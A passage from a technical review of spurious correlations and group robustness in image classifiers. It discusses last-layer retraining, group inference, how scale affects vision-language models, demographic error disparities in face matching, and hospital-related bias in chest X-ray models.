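The kind of unevenness might explain the conflict. In tests on 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the last layer helped under spurious correlation and class imbalance but not under attribute imbalance. When a rare attribute is unrelated to the class, the last layer has no bad weighting for rebalancing to correct.

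This could account for Dullerud and colleagues' colour experiment, where sampling rare colours more often for the downstream classifier barely reduced the accuracy gap. But it does not explain the species experiment, because removing photographs of whole species is a form of class imbalance, and Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing helps with class imbalance.

Their evidence on attribute imbalance also has limited bearing on photographs. Only two of the 12 datasets have attribute imbalance and no other kind, and these contain sentence pairs (MultiNLI) and chest X-rays. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both treat MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation.

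Izmailov and colleagues tested networks that identify 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images, with groups defined only by world region. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst region from about 31% to 42%, so retraining can help even when groups are defined by an attribute alone. However, the retraining and test images both came from later years than the original training images, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the later period.

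A more convincing explanation for the conflict is that the rare images in one study share more with the common images than those in the other do. Waterbirds on land are rare, but the training set also has 1,057 waterbirds on water, from which a network can learn what waterbirds look like. When a species has only three training photographs, the network has no other images of that species to learn from. It can learn about bills and wings in general from photographs of other species, but not necessarily about the details that distinguish this species from its closest relatives. The embedding itself did seem to be worse for the 50 species, since the cut also produced a large gap in Recall@1, which does not involve a downstream classifier.

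The studies also differ in other ways. Waterbirds has two classes, and the last layer receives 2,048 features. The bird embedding had to separate 200 species with 128 numbers, and its training loss compared distances instead of predicting classes. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

The size of the gap on the same embeddings also depended heavily on the choice of downstream classifier. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report a similar contrast on CUB-200 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on the bird photographs. Ordinary last-layer retraining reached 48.3% accuracy, while their own method of fitting the last layer to the same frozen features reached 72.9%. A poor result from a new classifier is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the necessary information.

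The results are consistent with two different problems, depending on whether the network could learn the core feature from common images. If it could, rebalancing the last layer can recover most of the lost accuracy, but if only the rare images contain the feature, the developer needs more of them or a better feature extractor. The species experiment probably involves both problems, since fitting separate classifiers to the two groups of species almost removed the gap.

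### Guessing the groups

Group subsampling, group reweighting and group DRO all need an attribute label for every training image. Last-layer retraining needs labels only for the held-out images, at most 1,199 instead of 4,795 on Waterbirds. Other methods try to infer the groups from a network's mistakes.

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the best-known example. It trains a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes and records which training images the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a dataset in which each of those images appears several times. The method depends on the assumption that the first network relies on the attribute, in which case that network's mistakes should mostly be minority images.

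Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give a formula for how well this should work. Let $\rho$ be the share of images whose attribute matches the class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of predictions that do not follow the attribute. The minority share of the mistakes is then

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{mistake}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

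With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, about 72% of the mistakes are minority images, although they make up only 5% of the data. If 10% of predictions depart from the attribute ($\varepsilon = 0.10$), the minority share falls to 32%, and most of the images repeated in the second network's training will be majority images that happened to be difficult.

In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, against 85.5% and 79.7% for standard training. Class reweighting, which is simpler and also trains without attribute labels, did better on both. JTT also relied heavily on attribute labels for model selection. Without them, its average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 19.7 points.

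Garg and colleagues use mistakes differently, building the guessed groups into the network. After a first round of training, their method splits each class into an "easy" branch for the images the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest. It then trains the network to predict both class and branch, and can repeat the split. For a new image, the highest-scoring branch gives both its class and its guessed group.

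With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. It needs no group labels, even for model selection, which uses the lowest validation accuracy among the method's own branches. The Waterbirds result is about 25 points above the paper's baseline for standard training, a figure of 63.3% copied from earlier work, but only 2.5 points above the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained by careful tuning with group labels.

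The branches matched the real groups fairly well. The hard landbird branch captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, the hard waterbird branch captured 74.4% of waterbirds on land, and the easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. But a branch can capture most of a small group and still consist mostly of other images, which would make it unreliable as a list of minority images. In a collection with the training proportions, the hard landbird branch would contain about 151 landbirds on water and could contain up to 269 landbirds on land.

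The next table sets the two papers from 2026 beside earlier results. All five studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Study | Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Group DRO | Training and model selection | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 | Group subsampling | Training and model selection | 89.1% | 85.6% |
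| Izmailov and colleagues, 2022 | Last-layer retraining | Retraining on validation images | 91.1% | About 89% |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026 | Adjusted features and a new last layer | Model selection | 93.1% | 89.2% (classes balanced) |
| Garg and colleagues, 2026 | Easy and hard branches | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |

The scores in the table have barely risen since 2019, and differences of one or two points are within the sampling error of the test sets. The number of group labels a developer needs to reach these scores has changed more.

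### When there are only two validation images

The smallest groups in Waterbirds and CelebA each have more than 100 validation images. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested several methods with far fewer. In most of their datasets, each minority group had eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. The exception was a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose smallest group had 93 training images.

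A ResNet-18 was first trained in the standard way, without pretraining, and attempts were then made to correct it. The table gives worst-group test accuracy when the correction methods had the true group labels. For every dataset except the follicle one, it uses the version with two equally small minority groups.

| Task and correlated attribute | Before correction | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Generated images |
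|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; visibility of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle; its size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, except on the follicles. One reason is that Delzer and Bender had no extra images for retraining, so they reused a balanced selection of the original training images, usually 32. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. For the follicles, they had 372 retraining images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, so there were still errors for retraining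 to correct.

The last column of the table comes from a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. An image generator alters each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A second network, used in place of a human expert, then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. These additions tend to enlarge the minority groups.

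Delzer and Bender then retrained only the last layer on the enlarged dataset. On the squares, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, compared with 4.8% for retraining on the 32 original images. Both figures come from the same frozen extractor, so its features must already have contained most of the necessary information, and the last layer lacked fresh minority images. The comparison favors the method, because the second network had trained on a balanced version of the data.

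Two validation images from a minority group are also too few for choosing a model, because measured accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier with 40% accuracy on the group has a 16% chance of getting both images right. Among 20 such classifiers with independent mistakes, there is a 97% chance that at least one will get both right. A classifier with 90% accuracy has a 19% chance of missing at least one image and being passed over for a worse one.

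Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings by validation score can miss the ones that do best on the test set, especially for methods with many settings to tune. This happened with one such method on the blond-hair task. Group DRO and last-layer retraining had this problem less, because they offered fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on validation by chance.

They also tried to find the groups automatically with spectral relevance analysis, which clusters images according to what influenced the network's predictions. This worked well only for the squares. In the smiling task, it put 30 images in a group that should have had 10, and only six of the 30 belonged there. In the blond-hair task, it tended to sort the photographs by background colour instead of gender and never produced usable groups.

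These failures do not contradict the better results of Garg and colleagues, whose CelebA training set had 1,387 blond men rather than about eight. The failures cannot be attributed to scarcity alone, because Delzer and Bender did not pretrain their networks, which may have left the networks with weaker features to begin with.

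## Whether larger models and more pretraining close the gap

Delzer and Bender used small networks without pretraining. Many developers instead start from a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, pretrained on millions or billions of photographs. "Scale" can mean more parameters, more pretraining images, or pretraining on images paired with text, and each could narrow or widen the gap.

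A network with more parameters can learn finer details of a bill or wing, but it can also memorise more of the training images that are exceptions to the usual pattern. A larger pretraining set contains more birds in unusual places, though most of its gulls will still be near water. Pretraining with text lets a user classify images by naming the classes, without training on an uneven dataset. But captions accompany whole scenes, so a network may learn to connect the word "duck" with ponds.

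### More parameters

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a family of image networks, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The models ranged from 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters, and all were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. The researchers trained without early stopping to see the full effect of memorisation.

The effect of network size depended on how the classes were balanced, a step that requires no attribute labels. With a suitable method, larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy on both datasets, and accuracy kept improving past the size needed to fit every training image. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell as networks grew. Average accuracy rose with size in either case, so a larger network trained on unbalanced classes can easily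 have a wider gap.

The suitable method differed between the datasets. On CelebA, sampling blond people more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during training, probably because the network was repeatedly trained on the same few blond men and memorised them. Removing some of the non-blond people worked better. This kept all the blond men and raised their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%.

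On Waterbirds, the same approach discards too many landbirds on water. The best method there cuts the landbirds to twice the number of waterbirds and then draws from both classes equally often, which keeps about 111 landbirds on water instead of 56. With these methods, the largest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 74.1% on CelebA.

These results limit what one can conclude from the 2020 study in which larger models did worse on minority groups. That study used small networks trained from scratch and linear classifiers on fixed features, while LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned whole pretrained networks. A pretrained network may already detect the shape of a bird's bill, which would let it fit unusual images without memorising them. But the 2020 experiments also upweighted the minority groups, whereas the 2024 ones balanced only the classes, so the comparison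 does not prove that pretraining made the difference.

The type of network matters too. LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. On Waterbirds, class balancing increased the benefit of using a larger ResNet. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy without changing the effect of size.

### More pretraining images

Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same design but different pretraining. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with 21,841 categories, and SWAG is a collection of public Instagram photographs labelled by hashtag. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the researchers could use attribute labels to choose models.

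| Network | Pretraining set | Images | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 76.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 74.5% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| ViT-B | SWAG | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | OpenAI's image-text pairs | 400 million | 40.4% | 78.2% |
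| ViT-B, CLIP | LAION-2B image-text pairs | 2.3 billion | 39.6% | 75.5% |

For ViT-B with ordinary labels, the larger pretraining sets raised worst-group accuracy by 31.5 points under standard training. After last-layer retraining, the gain was only 7.1 points, so rebalancing already provides much of the benefit of the extra pretraining. ResNet-50 did not clearly benefit. Its score fell by two points in this comparison, but rose from 67.0% to 74.5% when model selection did not use attribute labels.

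Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining sets seem to help. The number of images cannot be the only reason, since the two CLIP networks were pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-21K contains but did worst after fine-tuning. The pretraining sets also differ in their categories and how they were labelled. The gain for ViT-B was only 8.3 points on chest X-rays, which look nothing like Instagram photographs.

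In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) changed the size and position of objects in ImageNet photographs. Most of the pretrained models they tested still relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. Benchmarks with large, centred objects may therefore understate this reliance.

### Classifying with text

Vision-language models such as CLIP use one network to embed images and another to embed text, and training brings each image close to its own caption. This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification without any training on the task. The user writes a description $t_c$ of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model picks the description closest to the image:

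$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks, and sim is cosine similarity, which is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions.

A zero-shot classifier is not trained on the 95% correlation in the Waterbirds training set, but the background can still affect its answer. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 images, then compared each image's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. The average similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels.

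If an image's embedding is roughly such a sum, its similarity to a description is roughly a sum too. Suppose the bird raises the score for "waterbird" by 0.03 relative to "landbird", while a forest behind it lowers that score by 0.05. The model will answer "landbird", even though it has detected the features of a waterbird. In Zaazou and Thomas's zero-shot tests on Waterbirds, CLIP had an average accuracy of 74.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 72.4% and 50.9%.

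### A study of 194 vision-language models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 public models on zero-shot classification of ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars images. The models include many versions of CLIP and SigLIP, have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion images. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can mislead the classifier. The descriptions used for UrbanCars, such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car", mention neither.

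The table shows rank correlations, which equal 1 if the larger model or dataset always does better and are near 0 if there is no consistent trend.

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the pretraining set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of networks that differed only in size. The larger network did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On average, its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

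The average decline on UrbanCars comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2. On average, the larger network scored 14.9 points lower in their nine pairs and 1.5 points higher in the other 17. Results also varied erratically within families. As one series of CLIP networks grew, its worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then to 70.0% and 78.4%. Almost all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 test images per group and a standard error of about 4 points, too small to explain swings of more than 20 points.

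Some of these swings may have little to do with backgrounds. If a model's scores for "pickup" are slightly too high, it will misclassify many city cars in every setting, and its worst-group accuracy will fall. The wording of the descriptions can shift these scores. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 other templates, the correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

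The study found some evidence that larger models make more use of context. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when neither did. For the size of the pretraining set, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the quantity and quality of training data predict worst-group accuracy better than model size does. As evidence that quality matters, they compare models trained on a filtered dataset, DFNDR-2B, with models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. On UrbanCars, the models trained on filtered data averaged 78.7% and the others averaged 54.1%, a difference they attribute to filtering alone.

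Their other results make this doubtful. DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the data behind CommonPool-1B, yet models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. Filtering may matter more on CelebA, where the averages were 81.1% with DataComp-1B and 52.7% with CommonPool-1B. Adding more data also seems to help only up to a point. On UrbanCars, models trained on unfiltered pools of 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion images averaged 21.2%, 40.7%, 62.0% and 60.8%, respectively. These averages cover different networks, so they are only a rough guide.

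The practical warning about overall accuracy is better supported. Two models scored 83.0% and 83.1% on ImageNet but 31.2% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars. But the study reports no average accuracy for CelebA or UrbanCars, so it cannot show whether the gap within either benchmark grew or shrank with scale.

### Telling a model to ignore the background

Some vision-language models can answer questions in words, which allows a user to warn them about a misleading attribute. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tried this with Qwen3-VL on Waterbirds. They asked whether each picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and told the model to ignore the background. Their results from June 2026 include these:

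| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training without minority groups | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-50, swapped backgrounds, without minority groups | 95.1% | 92.2% |

Qwen3-VL did much worse without the instruction, but a user can only give such a warning after identifying the misleading attribute. Training the ResNet-50 in the last row also relied on knowing this attribute. Its training images showed birds cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds, which removed the correlation even though the original data contained no minority images.

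Roder and Schweighofer do not report a score for each group. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, Qwen3-VL must have averaged about 88.5% on the other three, or about 96.6% if the worst group was landbirds on water. The mislabelled landbirds may also have lowered its score, since Qwen3-VL, unlike the trained networks, could not learn the benchmark's errors.

The CLIP result shows that scores transfer poorly between benchmarks. This network was one of only six to rank in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars in the July study, with worst-group accuracies of 87.6% and 78.4%. On Waterbirds it scored 31.5%, about 20 points below the much smaller CLIP network that Zaazou and Thomas tested, although differences in the text descriptions may explain part of the gap.

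### Recognising birds or familiar photographs

None of these tests checked whether the Waterbirds photographs were in the model's pretraining data, which is possible because CUB-200, the source of the bird images, has been public since 2011. A high score could therefore reflect memory of those photographs rather than an ability to recognise birds by their features. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that familiarity with dogs helps explain why CLIP did well on Spawrious, where its worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%. Unlike memory of particular test photographs, general familiarity with dogs is useful for classifying new photographs.

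The Waterbirds test set pairs birds with backgrounds at random, so a model's pretraining data should be about as likely to include the birds placed on land as those placed on water. Prior exposure is therefore unlikely to create an accuracy gap between backgrounds, but it could hide one. A model that has memorized a photograph of a gull may classify the bird correctly whatever the background. A large gap is good evidence that a model uses the background, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it would ignore the background in new photographs.

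Zaazou and Thomas averaged the embeddings of each cut-out bird over many backgrounds, then trained an image network to produce that average whatever the background. The network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90% even when the later training data contained no minority-group images. The cut-out birds came from CUB-200, which also supplied the birds in Waterbirds. To separate the effect of seeing these photographs from that of their training method, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control network to classify the same pasted images in the ordinary way. It scored lower, which suggests that seeing the photographs was not enough to reach that accuracy.

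Another of their experiments shows that a network can score well on a benchmark without learning features that work elsewhere. They replaced the averaged embeddings with two arbitrary targets, one for each class. The network still learned to ignore the backgrounds in pasted images like those in its training, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on them, but it reached only 11.7% in a test with real photographs.

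Context can also be useful, so training a model to ignore it may make the model less accurate on some images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models trained on images with misleading context became more accurate on new kinds of misleading context but less accurate on ordinary images.

Newer models also make mistakes when an object does not fit its surroundings. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.5. In one task, an image editor replaced an expected object with an unexpected one, for example swapping the microscope in a laboratory for a toaster. The models answered four questions about which object was present before and after the change, and got all four right in 0% to 10% of cases.

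Lan and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly, so those scores do not measure how often the models fail in general. They did not use the other five models to select questions, yet those models did almost as badly, so they seem to share many of Gemini's weaknesses. The test has no groups like those in Waterbirds. Several of the companies that made the models have since released newer ones.

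## Images of people

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin type. The least accurate program for darker-skinned women misclassified 34.7% of them, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

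Each group combined gender with skin type, much as the Waterbirds groups combine bird type with background. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* cites the audit as an example of how ignoring such combinations can hide a disparity entirely.

A follow-up audit in 2019 found that newer versions from all three companies made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, so the gap was avoidable. But neither audit could establish its cause, because the companies had not published their training data. A shortage of darker-skinned women in that data would explain the errors, but poorly exposed photographs might also have contributed.

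### Matching two faces

A gender classifier takes one photograph and picks a label from a fixed list. A face matcher takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, who need not have appeared in its training data. As in the bird experiments of Dullerud and colleagues, a network $\phi$ turns each photograph into an embedding. The system declares a match if the two embeddings are similar enough:

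$$\text{sim}\big(\phi(x_1),\, \phi(x_2)\big) \ge T$$

A matcher can fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative) or match photographs of two different people (a false positive). Raising the threshold $T$ reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Most systems use one threshold for everyone, so a group whose members have unusually similar embeddings will have more false positives.

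The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms that developers submit. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

Large differences remain. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed NIST results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives rates for women with the same algorithm and threshold. Each rate is for pairs of different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

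| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20 to 35, Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Women aged 20 or under, Kenya | 1 in 200 |
| Women over 65, Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

These figures are approximate, since the December guide gives 1 in 16,000 for the same group of Polish men. They also describe only one algorithm, and others have much smaller differences. Even with the lower Polish figure, the rate for the older Nigerian women is more than 200 times as high.

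Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reported that the differences had persisted in NIST's latest results. Results are better for age estimation, which, like gender classification, uses a single photograph. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms in May, but progress on one of these tasks is not evidence of progress on the other.

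### Searching a gallery

Police forces and shops often compare one face with a whole gallery of stored photographs. A search can then go wrong once for every person in the gallery, so a tiny false match rate can still produce many errors. NIST gives an approximate formula for the share of searches that return a false match when the person is not in the gallery:

$$\text{false positive rate}_i \approx \sum_j n_j \times \text{FMR}_{ij}$$

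Here $n_j$ is the number of gallery photographs from group $j$, and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the false match rate between groups $i$ and $j$. In NIST's invented example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. About 20% of searches for women then return a false match, compared with 0.8% of searches for men, although women are the minority in the gallery. (The formula fails for algorithms that do not compare the face with every gallery entry separately.)

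The makeup of the gallery can therefore make error rates uneven, independently of training. NIST's test gallery has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women were about 200 times as likely to return a false match as searches for East European women. The larger number of East Asian women accounts for a factor of only about 3.4, so the rest must come from the algorithm. With another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

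Who an error harms depends on how the system is used. When an airline uses face matching for boarding, a false negative means a passenger has to show papers. When a stadium searches for people on a watchlist, almost everyone it scans is a bystander, and a false positive may get one of them removed or detained. NIST cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches.

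### What might cause the matching errors

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives and false positives to different causes. False negatives depend strongly on image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better cameras would reduce these errors, but more varied training data might not.

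False positive rates differ between groups even when every photograph is a well-lit portrait. NIST says underrepresentation in the training data can cause this. A network that has seen few faces from one region may not have learned the details that distinguish those faces from each other, so it may place their embeddings close together. The bird experiment lends this some support, because removing most photographs of 50 species made the network much worse at finding another bird of the same species.

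But NIST tests the algorithms as black boxes, without seeing their training data, so it cannot check whether those with the largest differences were trained on the least varied faces. Scarcity is a plausible cause, and some algorithms have small differences, which shows that the problem is not inherent to the faces, but NIST's results do not prove that scarcity is responsible.

A system's owner can reduce the harm without retraining. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which reduces false matches in that group but increases false negatives for everyone.

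### Hospitals as backgrounds

Medical classifiers are closer to the bird classifiers, because they assign each image a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Researchers often use two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California and MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, so some are wrong. The CXRMultisite benchmark combines X-rays from both collections, which makes the hospital a misleading clue to the diagnosis.

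A classifier can rely on where an X-ray was taken, just as it can rely on the background in Waterbirds. In a hypothetical example, an emergency hospital and a screening clinic each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 900 of the hospital's images and 100 of the clinic's. The scanner, the image processing or a text marker in the corner may reveal where each X-ray was taken. A classifier that uses only this clue is right 90% of the time, but it misses all 100 pneumonia cases at the clinic.

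Unlike in Waterbirds, the link between hospital and disease reflects a real difference in patients, so using it can improve average accuracy as long as the mix of patients stays the same. Researchers also cannot paste a patient's lungs into an image from another scanner as easily as they can paste a bird onto a new background, so an accuracy gap between hospitals may also reflect differences in the patients' ages or how ill they were.

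Rebalancing has worked less well in medicine than on Waterbirds. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) cites the MEDFAIR benchmark, in which no correction method consistently beat standard training. One possible reason is that medical researchers usually balance the data by sex, age or race, while the Waterbirds researchers know that the background is the misleading attribute.

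### Choosing which groups to balance

*Subgroups Matter* tested this explanation. It started from the chest X-ray model mentioned earlier, whose accuracy gap between the sexes came from chest drains and heart-monitor wires. Other researchers had tried and failed to close that gap by resampling the sexes.

To create a similar problem under controlled conditions, the researchers selected CheXpert images for a classifier that detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The misleading attribute was a pacemaker. In training, its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of images of the other. In the test set, every combination of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis was equally common.

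| CheXpert, standard training | Validation images, same bias as training | Balanced test images |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| Worst group by pacemaker | 86.9% | 55.4% |
| Worst group by sex | 84.1% | 63.3% |
| Gap between sexes | 11.6 points | 5.2 points |

A classifier that relied only on the pacemaker would have a 15-point gap between the sexes on the validation images and none on the test images. The measured gaps of 11.6 and 5.2 points suggest that most of the apparent sex gap came from the pacemaker. A developer who saw only the validation results would probably have tried to balance the sexes.

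The researchers built the same structure into three other datasets: handwritten digits, CelebA and online comments. They then applied group DRO and balanced sampling with different groupings. The table gives averages over all four datasets. The "observed group" is the grouping in which a developer would notice the gap, such as sex, and the "misleading attribute" is the attribute that causes the gap, such as the pacemaker.

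| Groups used for correction | Accuracy on the worst observed group | Gap between observed groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Observed group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Observed group and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Misleading attribute and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Misleading attribute, class and observed group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

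Balancing the observed groups did no better than balancing random ones. The researchers also conclude that this balancing can do harm, and report lower overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help, because the average drop of about one point is smaller than the variation between training runs.

They explain the results by measuring how close each grouping can bring the training data to the balanced test data. The distance is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the feature uniformity measure, applied to the shares of the eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis. The paper's formula reverses the order of the two distributions, but its figures match the version used here. Before any correction, the distance is 0.527. Balancing by sex leaves it unchanged because the sexes were already equally common. Balancing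 by pacemaker and diagnosis lowers it to 0.113, and balancing by all three attributes lowers it to zero.

Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis makes the two unrelated overall, but they still match in 73% of images of one sex and 36% of the other. This difference between the sexes accounts for the remaining 0.113, and may be why adding sex to the grouping helped slightly.

Developers rarely know which attribute is misleading their classifier, but two findings make this less of an obstacle. Splitting the correct groups further had little effect, so including an unnecessary attribute may be harmless. Correction also helped when the researchers gave half the images wrong group labels, with accuracy on the worst observed group averaging 74.1%, higher than with standard training. The experiments covered only misleading correlations, so they do not show that the observed group is the wrong choice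 when that group is simply scarce.

### Subclasses hidden inside a label

A single diagnosis can cover cases that look very different. Researchers call this hidden stratification, and a common example is a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier may learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

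Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, and a classifier detects the collapse in 95% of those and 50% of the others. It detects 86% of the cases overall. That rate could be the same for men and women, so comparing accuracy by sex would not reveal the gap between X-rays with and without a drain. Measuring that gap requires labeling which X-rays show one.

Broad categories of people can hide differences in the same way. *Subgroups Matter* cites a study of clinical risk models in which accuracy often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them. NIST has no records of ethnicity for its photographs, so it uses country of birth instead and leaves out countries with much recent migration, such as France and the United States. Its results therefore provide little information about how error rates differ between ethnic groups within those countries.

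### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, the training data will label some of that group's sick patients as healthy. Adding more data with the same bias will not correct this. Jones and colleagues argue that how much these wrong labels harm the model depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily the model can tell from the image which group a patient belongs to.

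Their argument starts from a rule of probability. For an image $x$, the chance of a positive label in the training data is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\, P(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the group. If the image reveals the group, one term dominates, and the model learns each group's labels separately, including the errors. If it does not, the model learns a mixture of the two.

Suppose a quarter of the sick patients in one of two equally large groups are labelled healthy, and let $p$ be the true probability that an image shows disease. A model that recognises the group learns a probability of $0.75p$ for its members. It reports disease only when the learned probability exceeds 0.5, so it misses images with $p$ between 0.50 and 0.67. A model that cannot recognise the group learns $0.875p$ for everyone. It misses only images with $p$ between 0.50 and 0.57, but in both groups.

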